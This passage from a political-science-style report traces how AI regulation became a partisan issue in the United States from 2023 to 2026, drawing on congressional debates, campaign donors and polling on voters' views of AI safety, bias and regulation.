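Some Republicans wanted stricter rules than Newsom did. Josh Hawley, a conservative senator from Missouri, worked on AI policy through 2023 with Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology. They made a populist argument, setting workers and families against powerful companies.

At a hearing on July 25, 2023, Hawley named his priorities as workers, children, consumers and national security. According to *The Future is Here* (2023), an account of the hearing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, he was confident that the big technology companies would profit from AI, as they had from social media, but worried about how AI would affect the American people. He entered into the record a newspaper article about contractors in Kenya who had screened descriptions of violence and abuse for an AI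 company, work described in the article as "traumatizing". He also wanted the industry to give Americans well-paid jobs.

Senators from both parties drew the same lesson from social media, that Congress had waited to act until the harm was done. When the Republican Marsha Blackburn asked whether the AI industry was mature enough to regulate itself, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said no.

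Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill to clarify that Section 230's protection for platforms would not extend to claims over generative AI. In September 2023 they announced a broader framework. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. It could audit those companies, and people harmed by AI could sue. The senators also wanted limits on exports to China, disclosure of how models work, and protections for children.

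Hawley and Vance both distrusted the large AI companies, but Vance wanted Congress to write fewer rules because he thought the companies would turn new ones to their advantage, while Hawley wanted stronger rules because he thought the companies would otherwise do as they liked. Both fears can be justified. Licensing can keep out small competitors, since a licence has a cost even for a company that has harmed nobody. Lawsuits do less to favour large companies, because a company pays damages for harm it has caused.

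Hawley's list of victims resembled Harris's, though he did not describe racial equity as a priority. He could therefore support rules on both current harms and powerful models without using the language that other Republicans called left-wing ideology. He later wrote more AI bills with Blumenthal, but in 2024 he had little influence on his party's platform, which promised only to remove rules.

### How technology money entered the campaign

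Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who ran one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, announced in July 2024 that they would support Trump. They said on their podcast that they were defending "little tech", meaning start-ups, against a government that they thought favoured established companies. On AI, they feared that rules like the Biden order's computing threshold would make it too expensive for new companies to compete.

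AI was only one of their reasons for supporting Trump. They also complained about Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency companies, in which their firm had invested heavily, and about his proposal to tax very rich people on gains from assets they had not yet sold. Venture capitalists hold much of their wealth in company shares that may take ten years to sell, so that tax could cost them more than any safety test. It is therefore impossible to say how much Trump's promise to repeal the order contributed to their support.

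Horowitz was also less committed to one side than the announcement suggested. In October he told his employees he would donate to groups supporting Harris, whom he had known for years. He still criticised Biden's technology policies but hoped Harris would change them.

Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, and spent more than $250 million on the election. He had also warned about AI for longer than almost anyone else in the industry. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On August 26, 2024, he wrote on X that SB 1047 was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it, because he had wanted AI regulation for over 20 years. Wiener told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other but had "common ground" on safety.

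Musk thus supported both a state bill and a candidate who had promised to repeal a less strict reporting rule. The two positions are compatible if AI did not decide his vote, and during the campaign he talked far more about immigration, free speech and government regulation of his other companies. He also owned xAI, a late entrant that might gain if the law slowed its rivals, though xAI would have faced the same duties once it trained a large enough model, and many of its rivals opposed the bill.

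Musk also distinguished between AI risks. He was willing to accept state regulation of catastrophic risk, but his company xAI later fought Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

| Person | Side in the presidential race | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | Democrat | Wrote it |
| Elon Musk | Backed Trump | For |
| Marc Andreessen | Backed Trump | Against |
| Zoe Lofgren | Democrat | Against |
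| Nancy Pelosi | Democrat | Against |
| Gavin Newsom | Democrat | Vetoed it |

Harris had wealthy supporters in the industry too. At the end of July, more than 100 venture capitalists pledged to vote for her, including Vinod Khosla, who had argued with Andreessen about open models, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. They mostly spoke about democracy, stable institutions and the rule of law, which they considered good for business, and did not ask for more regulation of AI.

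Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, said he hoped Harris would replace Lina Khan, the competition regulator whom Vance, the Republican candidate for vice president, had praised. Hoffman was therefore further than Vance from Biden's policy on the power of large technology companies.

### How people worried about catastrophe judged the candidates

People whose main concern was catastrophic risk also disagreed about the election. Many of them used online forums connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In August 2024, a group of volunteers in the movement urged others to set their projects aside for three months to help Harris win.

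Their argument did not depend on her having a detailed AI policy, and they conceded that they knew little about her views. It went roughly as follows:

1. Several leaders of AI companies expected AI to match human abilities within a few years. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, for example, gave it an even chance by 2028. The next president might therefore be in office at a decisive time.
2. What the candidates were saying about AI mattered less than how they would respond to new evidence of danger.
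3. Harris would respond better, because she would appoint more competent people, respect scientific evidence and work with allies. Trump had promised to repeal the Biden order, and some of his leading supporters wanted to speed AI up.
4. The election would be close, probably within 300,000 votes, so donations and volunteers could affect it.

For the fourth premise, they estimated that $10 million of well-directed spending had a 0.16 percent (1 in 625) chance of changing the result. Even if later spending worked as well as the first $10 million, donors would spend an average of $6.25 billion for each election they changed ($10 million / 0.0016). The case for giving therefore depended on the third premise, because the spending was worthwhile only if Harris would be enormously better than Trump.

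Critics doubted that Harris deserved credit for the Biden order, and read her London speech as a rebuke to Sunak for concentrating on extinction. One critic thought her questions about an elderly patient and a threatened woman showed that she did not understand the word "existential". Her defenders replied that she might take extinction seriously and still find it easier to win support for regulation by talking about harms people could see. In the White House briefing before the speech, her staff distinguished between harm to humanity and harm to individuals, which supports her defenders at least on whether she understood the word.

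Others thought campaigning for Harris could damage the cause of AI safety even if she was the better candidate. They expected more people to worry about AI as the evidence grew, unless the subject became so partisan that half the country felt obliged to dismiss it. Safety advocates who openly joined one party might make that more likely. This is a serious objection because the benefit of electing Harris would last four or eight years, while a reputation for partisanship could last longer. But a group that refuses to take sides gives up any influence over who is in power when the evidence arrives.

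A third group doubted that the election would much affect the risk of extinction from AI. People who tell pollsters that they worry about AI may still not support the shutdowns this group thought necessary, and investors with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would resist shutdowns under either president.

Trump's supporters on the forums began their case with the AI race against authoritarian countries. They argued that if someone was going to build extremely powerful AI, it should be the United States, and that Trump was more likely to let American companies build it. Some also thought his unpredictability would deter rivals and that he would strike better deals with China and Russia than Harris could. They expected his administration to leave people freer because it would cut regulations that officials could use against their opponents.

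Critics mainly replied that people had used the race argument before with poor results. Someone who believes a machine could destroy humanity needs a very good reason to build it faster, and talking loudly about a race may push the other side to join it. One critic thought that encouraging AI companies to see themselves in a race might have been the movement's worst mistake, and feared that the movement was now encouraging governments to do the same. He argued that even if the race was real, the United States might do better with careful diplomacy and stronger cybersecurity than by hurrying and giving its models away.

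The volunteers were right that the election would be close. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a total of about 230,000 votes, and would have lost the presidency without those states. The volunteers were also right that he would repeal the order and that supporters who wanted faster development would gain influence, as they did when he made the investor David Sacks his AI adviser. But his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute instead of closing it, a milder outcome than some volunteers had feared.

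The clearest test of their second premise came in September 2026, when Trump dismissed new safety warnings, which is roughly how they had expected him to respond to evidence. It is not yet known whether their timetable will hold. In November 2026, Digg reported that Legg gave better than even odds of "minimal" AGI, or human-level AI, before 2028.

The forecast that Trump would leave people freer has held up poorly for AI companies. His administration wrote rules on the political content of the models it buys and punished Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. The forecast about better deals didn't include a specific deal or date, so nobody can say whether it came true.

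Nobody can test the predictions about Harris either, because she lost. Newsom's veto five weeks before the election is a reason to treat them cautiously. Newsom, a Democrat, accepted that catastrophic risk needed action but still rejected the strongest bill on it that any American legislature had passed.

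## What voters thought and how party cues moved them

Most voters heard little about AI from either party in 2024, so they had no particular reason to divide over it the way their leaders did. In polls from 2023 and 2024, Republican and Democratic voters differed on some questions, but often in the opposite direction from the politicians. Republican voters were more worried about AI than Democratic voters and less confident that the government could regulate it.

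### Which party worried more

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 52 percent of adults surveyed in the summer of 2023 felt more concern than excitement about the spread of AI into everyday life, compared with 38 percent a year earlier. The 11,201 respondents could also answer that they were more excited than concerned, or equally both.

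The figure was 59 percent among Republicans and 46 percent among Democrats, counting independents with the party they leaned towards. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, made the same comparison with a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults and found 50 percent among Republicans and 51 percent among Democrats. The national figure barely moved between 2023 and 2026, according to McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, even though Republicans had become less worried and Democrats more worried.

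Many people were probably thinking about jobs when they answered, though the question does not cover the reasons for their concern. Neither party's leaders stressed jobs as much as bias or China. McClain and Park found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

The parties also switched positions on whether the government could regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) compares the answers of 5,119 adults with those from 2024.

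| Answer | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Republicans 59%, Democrats 46% (2023) | Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% (2025) |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans 70%, Democrats 54% (2024) | Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% (2026) |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans 60%, Democrats 59% (2024) | Republicans 53%, Democrats 65% (2026) |

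People were judging Biden's government in 2024 and Trump's in 2026, so their answers are partly opinions about the president. That explains the answers about companies less well, since the parties agreed on that question in 2024 and differed by 12 points two years later. Democrats may have trusted the companies less after some well-known technology leaders allied themselves with Trump, but the pollsters did not ask for reasons.

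Republicans' answers may also depend heavily on a small change in wording. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans told Pew that they trusted "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively and 38 percent did not, according to Anderson and Bishop. Eleven months later, 61 percent lacked confidence in "the U.S. government" to do so. Some may have changed their minds, but it is also easier for a conservative to express trust in the country than in its government.

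### Support for regulation

Majorities of both parties wanted AI regulated before the 2024 election. In a Pew survey from 2023 reported by Governing, 67 percent worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating generative AI. The opposite worry, that it would go too far, was more common among Republicans (39 percent) than Democrats (about a quarter). When Pew asked about AI regulation in 2024, 58 percent chose the answer about too little regulation and 21 percent the one about too much, by the account of Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*

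The University of Maryland asked about specific proposals in 2024, unlike these more general questions, and The Fulcrum published the results. Seventy-four percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted the government to be able to audit AI programs that make decisions and to require companies to fix any problems. Sixty-eight percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats supported a new federal agency for AI. That is more than Biden asked for in his order, which Republican leaders promised to repeal a few months later.

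The university's method probably affects these numbers. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from its Program for Public Consultation, describes a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults who read a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against each proposal before answering. The results show what people think after a few minutes of balanced reading, which few voters do before an election. Still, overall support for labels on publicly shared deepfakes moved only a few points between 2024 and 2025, when 83 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats wanted them, according to the University of Maryland.

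Later polls worded their questions in various ways, and their results differed on which party's supporters were more in favour of regulating AI. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports slightly more support among Republicans. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more support among Democrats, as did the AI Policy Institute, whose poll appears in Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 citizens during Trump's second term.

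| Pollster | What respondents supported or thought | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt University, March 2026 | Regulating technology companies as AI spreads | 61% | 56% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | More regulation of AI | 61% | 74% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Government review of the most advanced models before release | 64% | 76% |
| Annenberg | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 77% |

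Of these pollsters, the AI Policy Institute advocates stricter AI rules and Navigator is a progressive organisation. But their figures for Republicans are close to Vanderbilt's, so there is little sign that they exaggerated Republican support. An advocacy group can influence the result more through its choice of question. For example, a "formal review process" sounds prudent, and the AI Policy Institute might have found less support if it had mentioned that a review could delay a useful product.

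Support among Democrats varies much more between the polls, from 56 to 77 percent. It was highest when the question was whether the government had done too little, perhaps because Democrats could use that answer to criticise Trump. The party gap in the Annenberg survey was 24 points, which is small compared with the gaps of 65 to 76 points on most other issues, but ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* overstates this when it describes the gap as shrinking "to almost nothing".

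### Catastrophe and bias in the polls

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) contains one of the few party comparisons on dangerous AI from the campaign period. In the last week of June 2024, the researchers asked people whether all work on powerful AI and all use of it should stop immediately and stay banned for now. Among respondents given no other information, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats agreed.

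About 500 people from each party answered under those conditions, so chance is unlikely to explain an 11-point gap. But they were paid volunteers from an online platform, and the researchers did not try to make this sample representative, so the percentages may not hold for all voters. Republican respondents were more willing than Democrats to ban powerful AI altogether, yet a week later their party promised in its platform to repeal a rule that only required companies to report their tests.

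Two years later, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults to imagine they were developing AI and saw signs it could destroy humanity. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, reports that 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans would stop and hope other laboratories did the same. The parties seem to have changed places again, but the questions differ too much to prove it. People who would stop work if they saw such signs might still oppose a ban today. Wilkins overlooks this when he concludes that most respondents would end AI's expansion entirely if they could.

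In the same poll, the race with China divided people who agreed about the danger. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping the lead.

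Voters answer very differently when a question leaves out the race with China. In *Trump and AI*, a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Safety is easy to prefer when the alternative is an abstract word like "innovation". Republican leaders who talked about China were therefore making an argument that appealed to their voters, while an attack on safety itself might not have.

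Polls are less informative about bias. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025) found that 55 percent of the public were extremely or very concerned about it in 2024, the same share as among AI experts. About as many were this concerned about job losses (56 percent), and more were about inaccurate information (66 percent). This national figure for bias cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats had the same problem in mind. A Democrat thinking of hiring software and a Republican thinking of Gemini's images of Vikings could both have called themselves very concerned about bias.

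### How a party cue works

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about which position their side holds. Cues matter most on unfamiliar issues. A voter may have no opinion on whether AI developers should report their test results, but she probably knows whether she trusts Trump. If a Republican hears that he wants to repeal the reporting rule, she learns her party's position before forming her own, and may adopt it. A Democrat who hears the same news may oppose the repeal because Trump supports it.

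For party cues to move voters, leaders must take a clear position and supporters must hear it. Cues also work better when supporters have no strong view already. AI was unfamiliar enough in 2024 to meet that last condition, but the others were mostly missing. Neither nominee talked about AI much, and prominent Republicans contradicted each other about catastrophic risk. Republicans were more consistent about "woke AI", so one would expect cues to have more effect on attitudes to bias than on attitudes to catastrophe.

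Voters may agree with their party's leaders because the leaders persuaded them, because the leaders follow the voters, or because both share an older belief, such as a dislike of regulation. To separate these explanations, a researcher could tell some randomly chosen people where their party stands, tell others nothing, and compare their opinions. Four studies offer evidence about party and AI, but none included this experiment.

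### Republican support rises above Democratic support

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) surveyed 11 Americans a day from April 18, 2024, and had 8,551 responses by the end of May 2026. It asked how much they agreed with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" and scored their answers on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days, rose until about April 2025, and then fell by almost one point a year, to 0.46 in the last 30 days.

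From December 2024 on, Republicans supported AI development more than Democrats did. Jones graphs the monthly averages but does not state the size of the gap. A small gap in a single month could be due to chance, because eleven people a day makes only about 330 a month, or perhaps 150 from each party. If a typical answer lay 1.7 points from the average (an assumption for illustration), chance could produce a gap of about 0.4 points. The pattern over many months is stronger evidence, and Jones confirms with a statistical test that support changed at different rates in the two parties.

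Jones suggests that people support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the federal government. Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024. His idea would help explain why Republicans became less concerned about AI in Pew's surveys while Democrats became more concerned.

The timing alone cannot prove the theory, because several other things happened around then. Jones mentions that Elon Musk's growing association with AI may have worried Democrats, and that Republicans may have liked AI better as it became more commercial. Trump had also begun to praise AI more, so some Republicans may have been following his cue and would have done so even if he had lost. Trump also did not take office until January 2025, so Republicans in December would have been responding to power they expected to have, which is plausible but makes the theory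 harder to test.

In *Americans' Support for AI Development*, an earlier analysis of roughly the first year, Jones found that support was rising overall, and faster among Republicans. So Democrats turning against AI after losing the election cannot alone explain why Republicans overtook them.

The survey covers only one transfer of power, so the next Democratic president would provide a better test. If the pattern depends on which party holds power, Republican support should fall and Democratic support should rise, even if neither party changes its policy. If it depends on party cues, support should follow what the leaders say. A change of the party in power cannot explain the overall decline since April 2025, because Republicans governed throughout.

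Jones's respondents were also unrepresentative of the country. Only about 5 percent were 65 or older, and older Americans have usually been among the most worried about AI in Pew's surveys.

### What local officials thought of bias audits

Party cues would probably reach people who work in politics first. Researchers surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of bias audits for AI used in hiring (coefficient −0.386) and of rules to make AI safe, robust and fair (coefficient −0.307).

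The coefficient is the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' average scores after adjusting for other characteristics, and the minus sign means that Republicans scored lower. If one point separates "somewhat support" from "strongly support", a coefficient of −0.386 lowers the average as much as if about 39 in every 100 Republicans answered one step lower than comparable Democrats. Republicans' support for audits was clearly weaker, but this does not mean that they opposed them, since officials who answered "somewhat support" were still in favor.

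A majority of the policymakers favoured government oversight of AI, and Republicans moved towards majority support for regulation between the two surveys. The second coefficient is also hard to interpret, because the proposal combined safety with fairness, as Harris later did in London. A Republican who wanted safe AI but distrusted the word "fair" could not support the safety part alone.

These officials already differed over bias audits before Trump first promised to repeal the Biden order in December 2023, so the 2024 campaign cannot have created the division. It may have come from earlier disputes about race and regulation. But local officials follow politics far more closely than most people do, so their views are a poor guide to what ordinary voters thought.

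### Safety and bias as separate reasons for moderation

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked about bias and safety separately. They surveyed 1,756 people in the United States and 1,800 in Germany about four reasons for adjusting an AI system's output: accuracy, safety, reducing bias, and promoting a vision of a better society. Safety included withholding instructions for a weapon and protecting privacy.

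Reducing bias and promoting an ideal of equality are easy to confuse. Suppose 40 of every 100 doctors are women, but an image generator shows women in only 10 of 100 pictures of doctors. A developer who wanted to reduce bias would raise the number to about 40. One who wanted to promote an ideal of equality might raise it to 50, although that is more than the actual share. Republicans who complained about "woke AI" usually attacked both aims at once.

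People in both countries most strongly supported moderation for accuracy and safety. They were more cautious about reducing bias and promoting ideals, especially in Germany. Americans supported all four goals more than Germans did. American attitudes were fairly uniform, although the researchers had expected Republicans to accept moderation for safety but oppose it for bias, because Republican leaders had presented the moderation of online speech as ideological. Political ideology had more influence in the United States than in Germany on support for promoting ideals, which of the four goals goes furthest beyond correcting errors.

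This fits what happened in the Senate Commerce Committee, where safety tests attracted Republican support more easily than equity did. But it suggests that senators disagreed more sharply than the public did. Many people seem to accept correcting a skewed system but are more doubtful about a developer using it to improve society. However, the survey asked about principles of moderation, not laws. Someone may want a company to reduce bias in its chatbot without wanting a federal agency to require it.

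### Blaming one party for deceptive AI

The June 2024 experiment by Jungherr and colleagues comes closest to testing how partisanship affects opinions about AI. They recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents, and randomly split each group into thirds. One third read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, another read about Republican candidates doing the same, and the rest read nothing.

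Both Democrats and Republicans recognised their own party's deception as a violation of campaign norms, but their opinion of the party did not fall. Deception by the opposing party did not lower their opinion of it either, and independents punished neither party. These results do not fit the explanation that people mainly defend their own side, since they would then excuse deception by their own party and punish it in the other.

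Reading about deceptive uses of AI changed what people thought of the technology. Democrats became more likely to support an immediate halt to powerful AI, whichever party the researchers had blamed for the deception. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, which did not single out a party, 38 percent of those who read about deceptive uses wanted a halt, compared with 29 percent of those who read nothing. The first group also favoured stricter oversight of AI in elections.

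Voters are thus unlikely to punish a party much for making a deepfake, though they become more hostile to AI in general. The texts were short and people read them only once, so a vivid fake that dominated the news for a week might hurt the party behind it more.

The researchers told people which party had misbehaved, not which party wanted to regulate AI, so the experiment does not show what happens when a party's leaders take a position on AI policy. A Republican might accept that deepfakes are wrong and still stop supporting a ban after hearing Trump call it censorship.

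### Voters in September 2026

Many Republicans still did not know what to think of Trump's AI policy almost two years after he won. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and 42 percent were unsure. Most Democrats had made up their minds, with 86 percent disapproving. Republicans also disagreed about what Trump wanted: 42 percent thought he put innovation first, 28 percent said safety, and 30 percent did not know his position and so could not adopt it.

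It was also unclear which party voters trusted more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll published on September 15. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Poll results were more consistent on what voters wanted. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI.

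Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Miami Herald that the shared concern offered "real potential rewards to either party" that could persuade the public its approach was right. In the Annenberg survey, 22 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump.

### What was already partisan in 2024

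In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2023, they had also been more afraid than Democrats that regulation would go too far. These attitudes matched what Republican leaders were saying, but people who generally distrust a Democratic government might have held these views without any cue about AI.

Concern about AI also split by party, but in the other direction. Republican voters were more worried than Democrats in 2023 and more willing to halt powerful AI in June 2024, while Republican Senator Ted Cruz was calling existential dangers theoretical. If voters had been following leaders like Cruz closely, Republicans should have been less worried than Democrats.

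Republicans and Democrats differed much less on most specific rules. Large majorities of both wanted audits and deepfake labels. They also had equally little confidence in AI companies. Jungherr and colleagues cite a Pew survey from the summer of 2024 in which Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about AI's effect on the presidential campaign.

Bias is the hardest case to judge. Local officials were already divided over bias audits in hiring, but ordinary Republicans were only 8 points less likely than Democrats to support government audits of AI that makes decisions. The Maryland question did not mention equity, race or sex, which Cruz's amendment would have made grounds for forbidding such audits. The gap might well have been wider if it had.

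## Which alignments lasted to the end of 2026

In 2024, voters' opinions about AI did not closely follow party lines, and political leaders' positions did so only partly. Two political science theories of how issues become partisan, both developed long before ChatGPT, are useful for judging what happened to AI over the next two years.

### Issue evolution and punctuated equilibrium

Edward Carmines and James Stimson set out the theory of issue evolution in a 1989 book about race in American politics. In the 1950s, Republicans in Congress supported civil rights slightly more than Democrats did, because many Democrats represented the segregated South. The 1958 elections brought more liberal northern Democrats into the Senate. In 1964 the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, voted against the Civil Rights Act. Politicians in the two parties then moved apart, and activists followed.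 Ordinary voters noticed last, and over many years some changed their opinions or party.

Carmines and Stimson thought this was rare. Most new issues fade or merge with a quarrel the parties already have. An issue is more likely to divide voters if it is "easy", meaning people can respond to it instinctively, without technical knowledge.

"Woke AI" is an easy issue in this sense, and it extends older quarrels about race and censorship, so the theory predicts that the parties would divide over it quickly and stay divided. Whether a model trained with 10²⁶ operations needs an outside evaluation is a hard issue. The theory predicts a party divide over it only if party leaders take clear, opposing positions and keep to them for years.

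Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones were more interested in timing. In their 1993 theory of punctuated equilibrium, a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls a subject for long periods, and policy changes in small steps, as long as people accept the group's way of describing the subject. After a disaster or a successful campaign, people may see the subject differently. Presidents, courts and voters then take it up, and policy can change very fast. One of their examples was nuclear power, which Americans associated with progress in the 1950s and with danger by the 1970s.

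For AI, this theory would predict years of quiet technical work at agencies such as NIST, then a burst of activity after a shock. It does not predict which party will take which side.

### Guns, climate and ozone

Gun control shows how one organisation can change an issue. Until the 1970s the National Rifle Association gave much of its attention to hunting and sport. At its 1977 convention in Cincinnati, members voted to replace leaders who wanted to concentrate on these with others who put the right to bear arms first. The parties later moved far apart on guns, though large majorities in both support some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

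Climate change also became partisan gradually. During his 1988 presidential campaign, the Republican George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect. But the remedies threatened the profits of coal and oil companies, which paid for campaigns against them. The remedies also involved taxes, regulation and treaties, which conservatives already disliked.

By contrast, Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated a treaty to phase down the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 in 1988. Scientists had found a hole over Antarctica, only a few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

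AI resembles ozone depletion in that only a few companies build the most powerful models and some of them have asked for rules. In most other ways it is closer to climate change, because nobody has a substitute for powerful models to sell, the money at stake is enormous, and the usual remedies are regulation and treaties. The AI industry, unlike the industries in those two cases, is divided over how much regulation it wants.

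### Should safety advocates keep away from the left?

Some people who campaign on catastrophic risk conclude from the climate example that they should keep their distance from causes the public associates with the left, including the campaign against biased algorithms. They argue that rules on powerful AI will have to outlast any one party's time in government, and that Republicans will reject both safety and equity if they come to see them as a package. In their view, an advocate who also comments on race or immigration gives sceptical Republicans a reason to stop listening and does nothing for safety. Few of these campaigners want open hostility towards people who work on bias, since that would only start another quarrel.

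Others reply that the left already distrusts technology companies, so it can supply activists, unions and votes that a neutral movement lacks. A party with a majority can also pass laws by itself, as California's Democrats did with SB 53. In 2022 Democrats in Congress passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes, and Vice President Harris broke the tie in the Senate.

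The climate law is evidence for both sides of the argument. Democrats would have had no law if they had waited for Republicans, but in July 2025 Republicans repealed much of its support for clean energy without any Democratic votes. Repeal may be tolerable for a subsidy that paid for some wind farms in the meantime, but it is worse for a rule meant to prevent a single irreversible accident, because that rule has to be in force when the dangerous model arrives.

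Keeping away from the left also works only if opponents acknowledge the distance. Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" in a dispute about military uses of AI that had nothing to do with hiring software or diversity.

### Safety testing under another name

In its first months, the second Trump administration closely followed the Republican arguments of 2024. Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025. Three weeks later, Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He repeated his suspicion of large companies that ask for safety rules. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

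In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but he kept the institute's work on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, which he described as demonstrable risks. The White House made the same choice in its action plan the following month, telling NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework and the renamed centre to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks.

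This is close to the voluntary testing body that the Senate Commerce Committee approved in July 2024, with the equity work removed. It supports the campaigners who wanted to separate AI bias from catastrophic risk, but only on voluntary testing.

Trump's allies also got something like the "Manhattan Projects" they had drafted plans for in 2024. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission of November 2025, in which Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' computers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. In the order, he compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It was aimed more at scientific discovery than at weapons, but the government was again offering the industry public investment ahead of regulation.

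### Ninety-nine votes to one

Republicans in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote, including a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. Ted Cruz's Senate version of the moratorium would have applied to states that wanted a share of certain federal broadband money.

Marsha Blackburn, who had sponsored the AI Safety Institute bill with Cantwell, objected to the moratorium. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew her support a day later, saying it did not protect children and artists well enough. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

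The vote count makes the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz voted to remove the provision he had written once it was clear he would lose, and many Republicans who voted with him would probably have passed the bill with the moratorium in it. There is better evidence of division outside the Senate, where seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill in the House, said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

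Neither theory would have predicted this result six months into a presidency friendly to the industry. Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the White House. Their leaders had given a fairly clear cue, but Republicans who cared about children, musicians or their own states' powers ignored it.

### The right's opponents of the AI industry

Steve Bannon, who advised Trump in his first term and hosts a popular right-wing podcast, campaigned against the moratorium. He considers the heads of AI companies an unaccountable elite. In October 2025 he and Susan Rice, who had worked for Obama and Biden, both signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

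Josh Hawley argued at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that AI threatened working people's livelihoods. National conservatives put nation, religion and family ahead of free markets, so they have fewer objections to regulating business than many Republicans do. Later that month, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to an Energy Department testing programme before release, and would fine those who did not at least $1 million a day. The bill was the successor to their 2023 licensing framework and went further than the Biden order.

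These Republicans have a consistent position but do not control the party, and most of them share its hostility to equity rules. They worry about workers, children, religion and the power of large companies, so they can agree with Democrats about testing a model and still disagree about what makes a hiring tool unfair.

### The fight over state laws continues

In November 2025, with Trump's encouragement, House Republican leaders tried to add a new override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up after objections from both parties. Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered onerous.

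An executive order cannot cancel a state law, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out. The president can only threaten lawsuits and cut funds, and courts might not allow either. AInauten's *As the US midterms approach, AI is going to emerge*, a digest of an article by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, therefore overstates the order's effect by describing it as blocking states from regulating AI.

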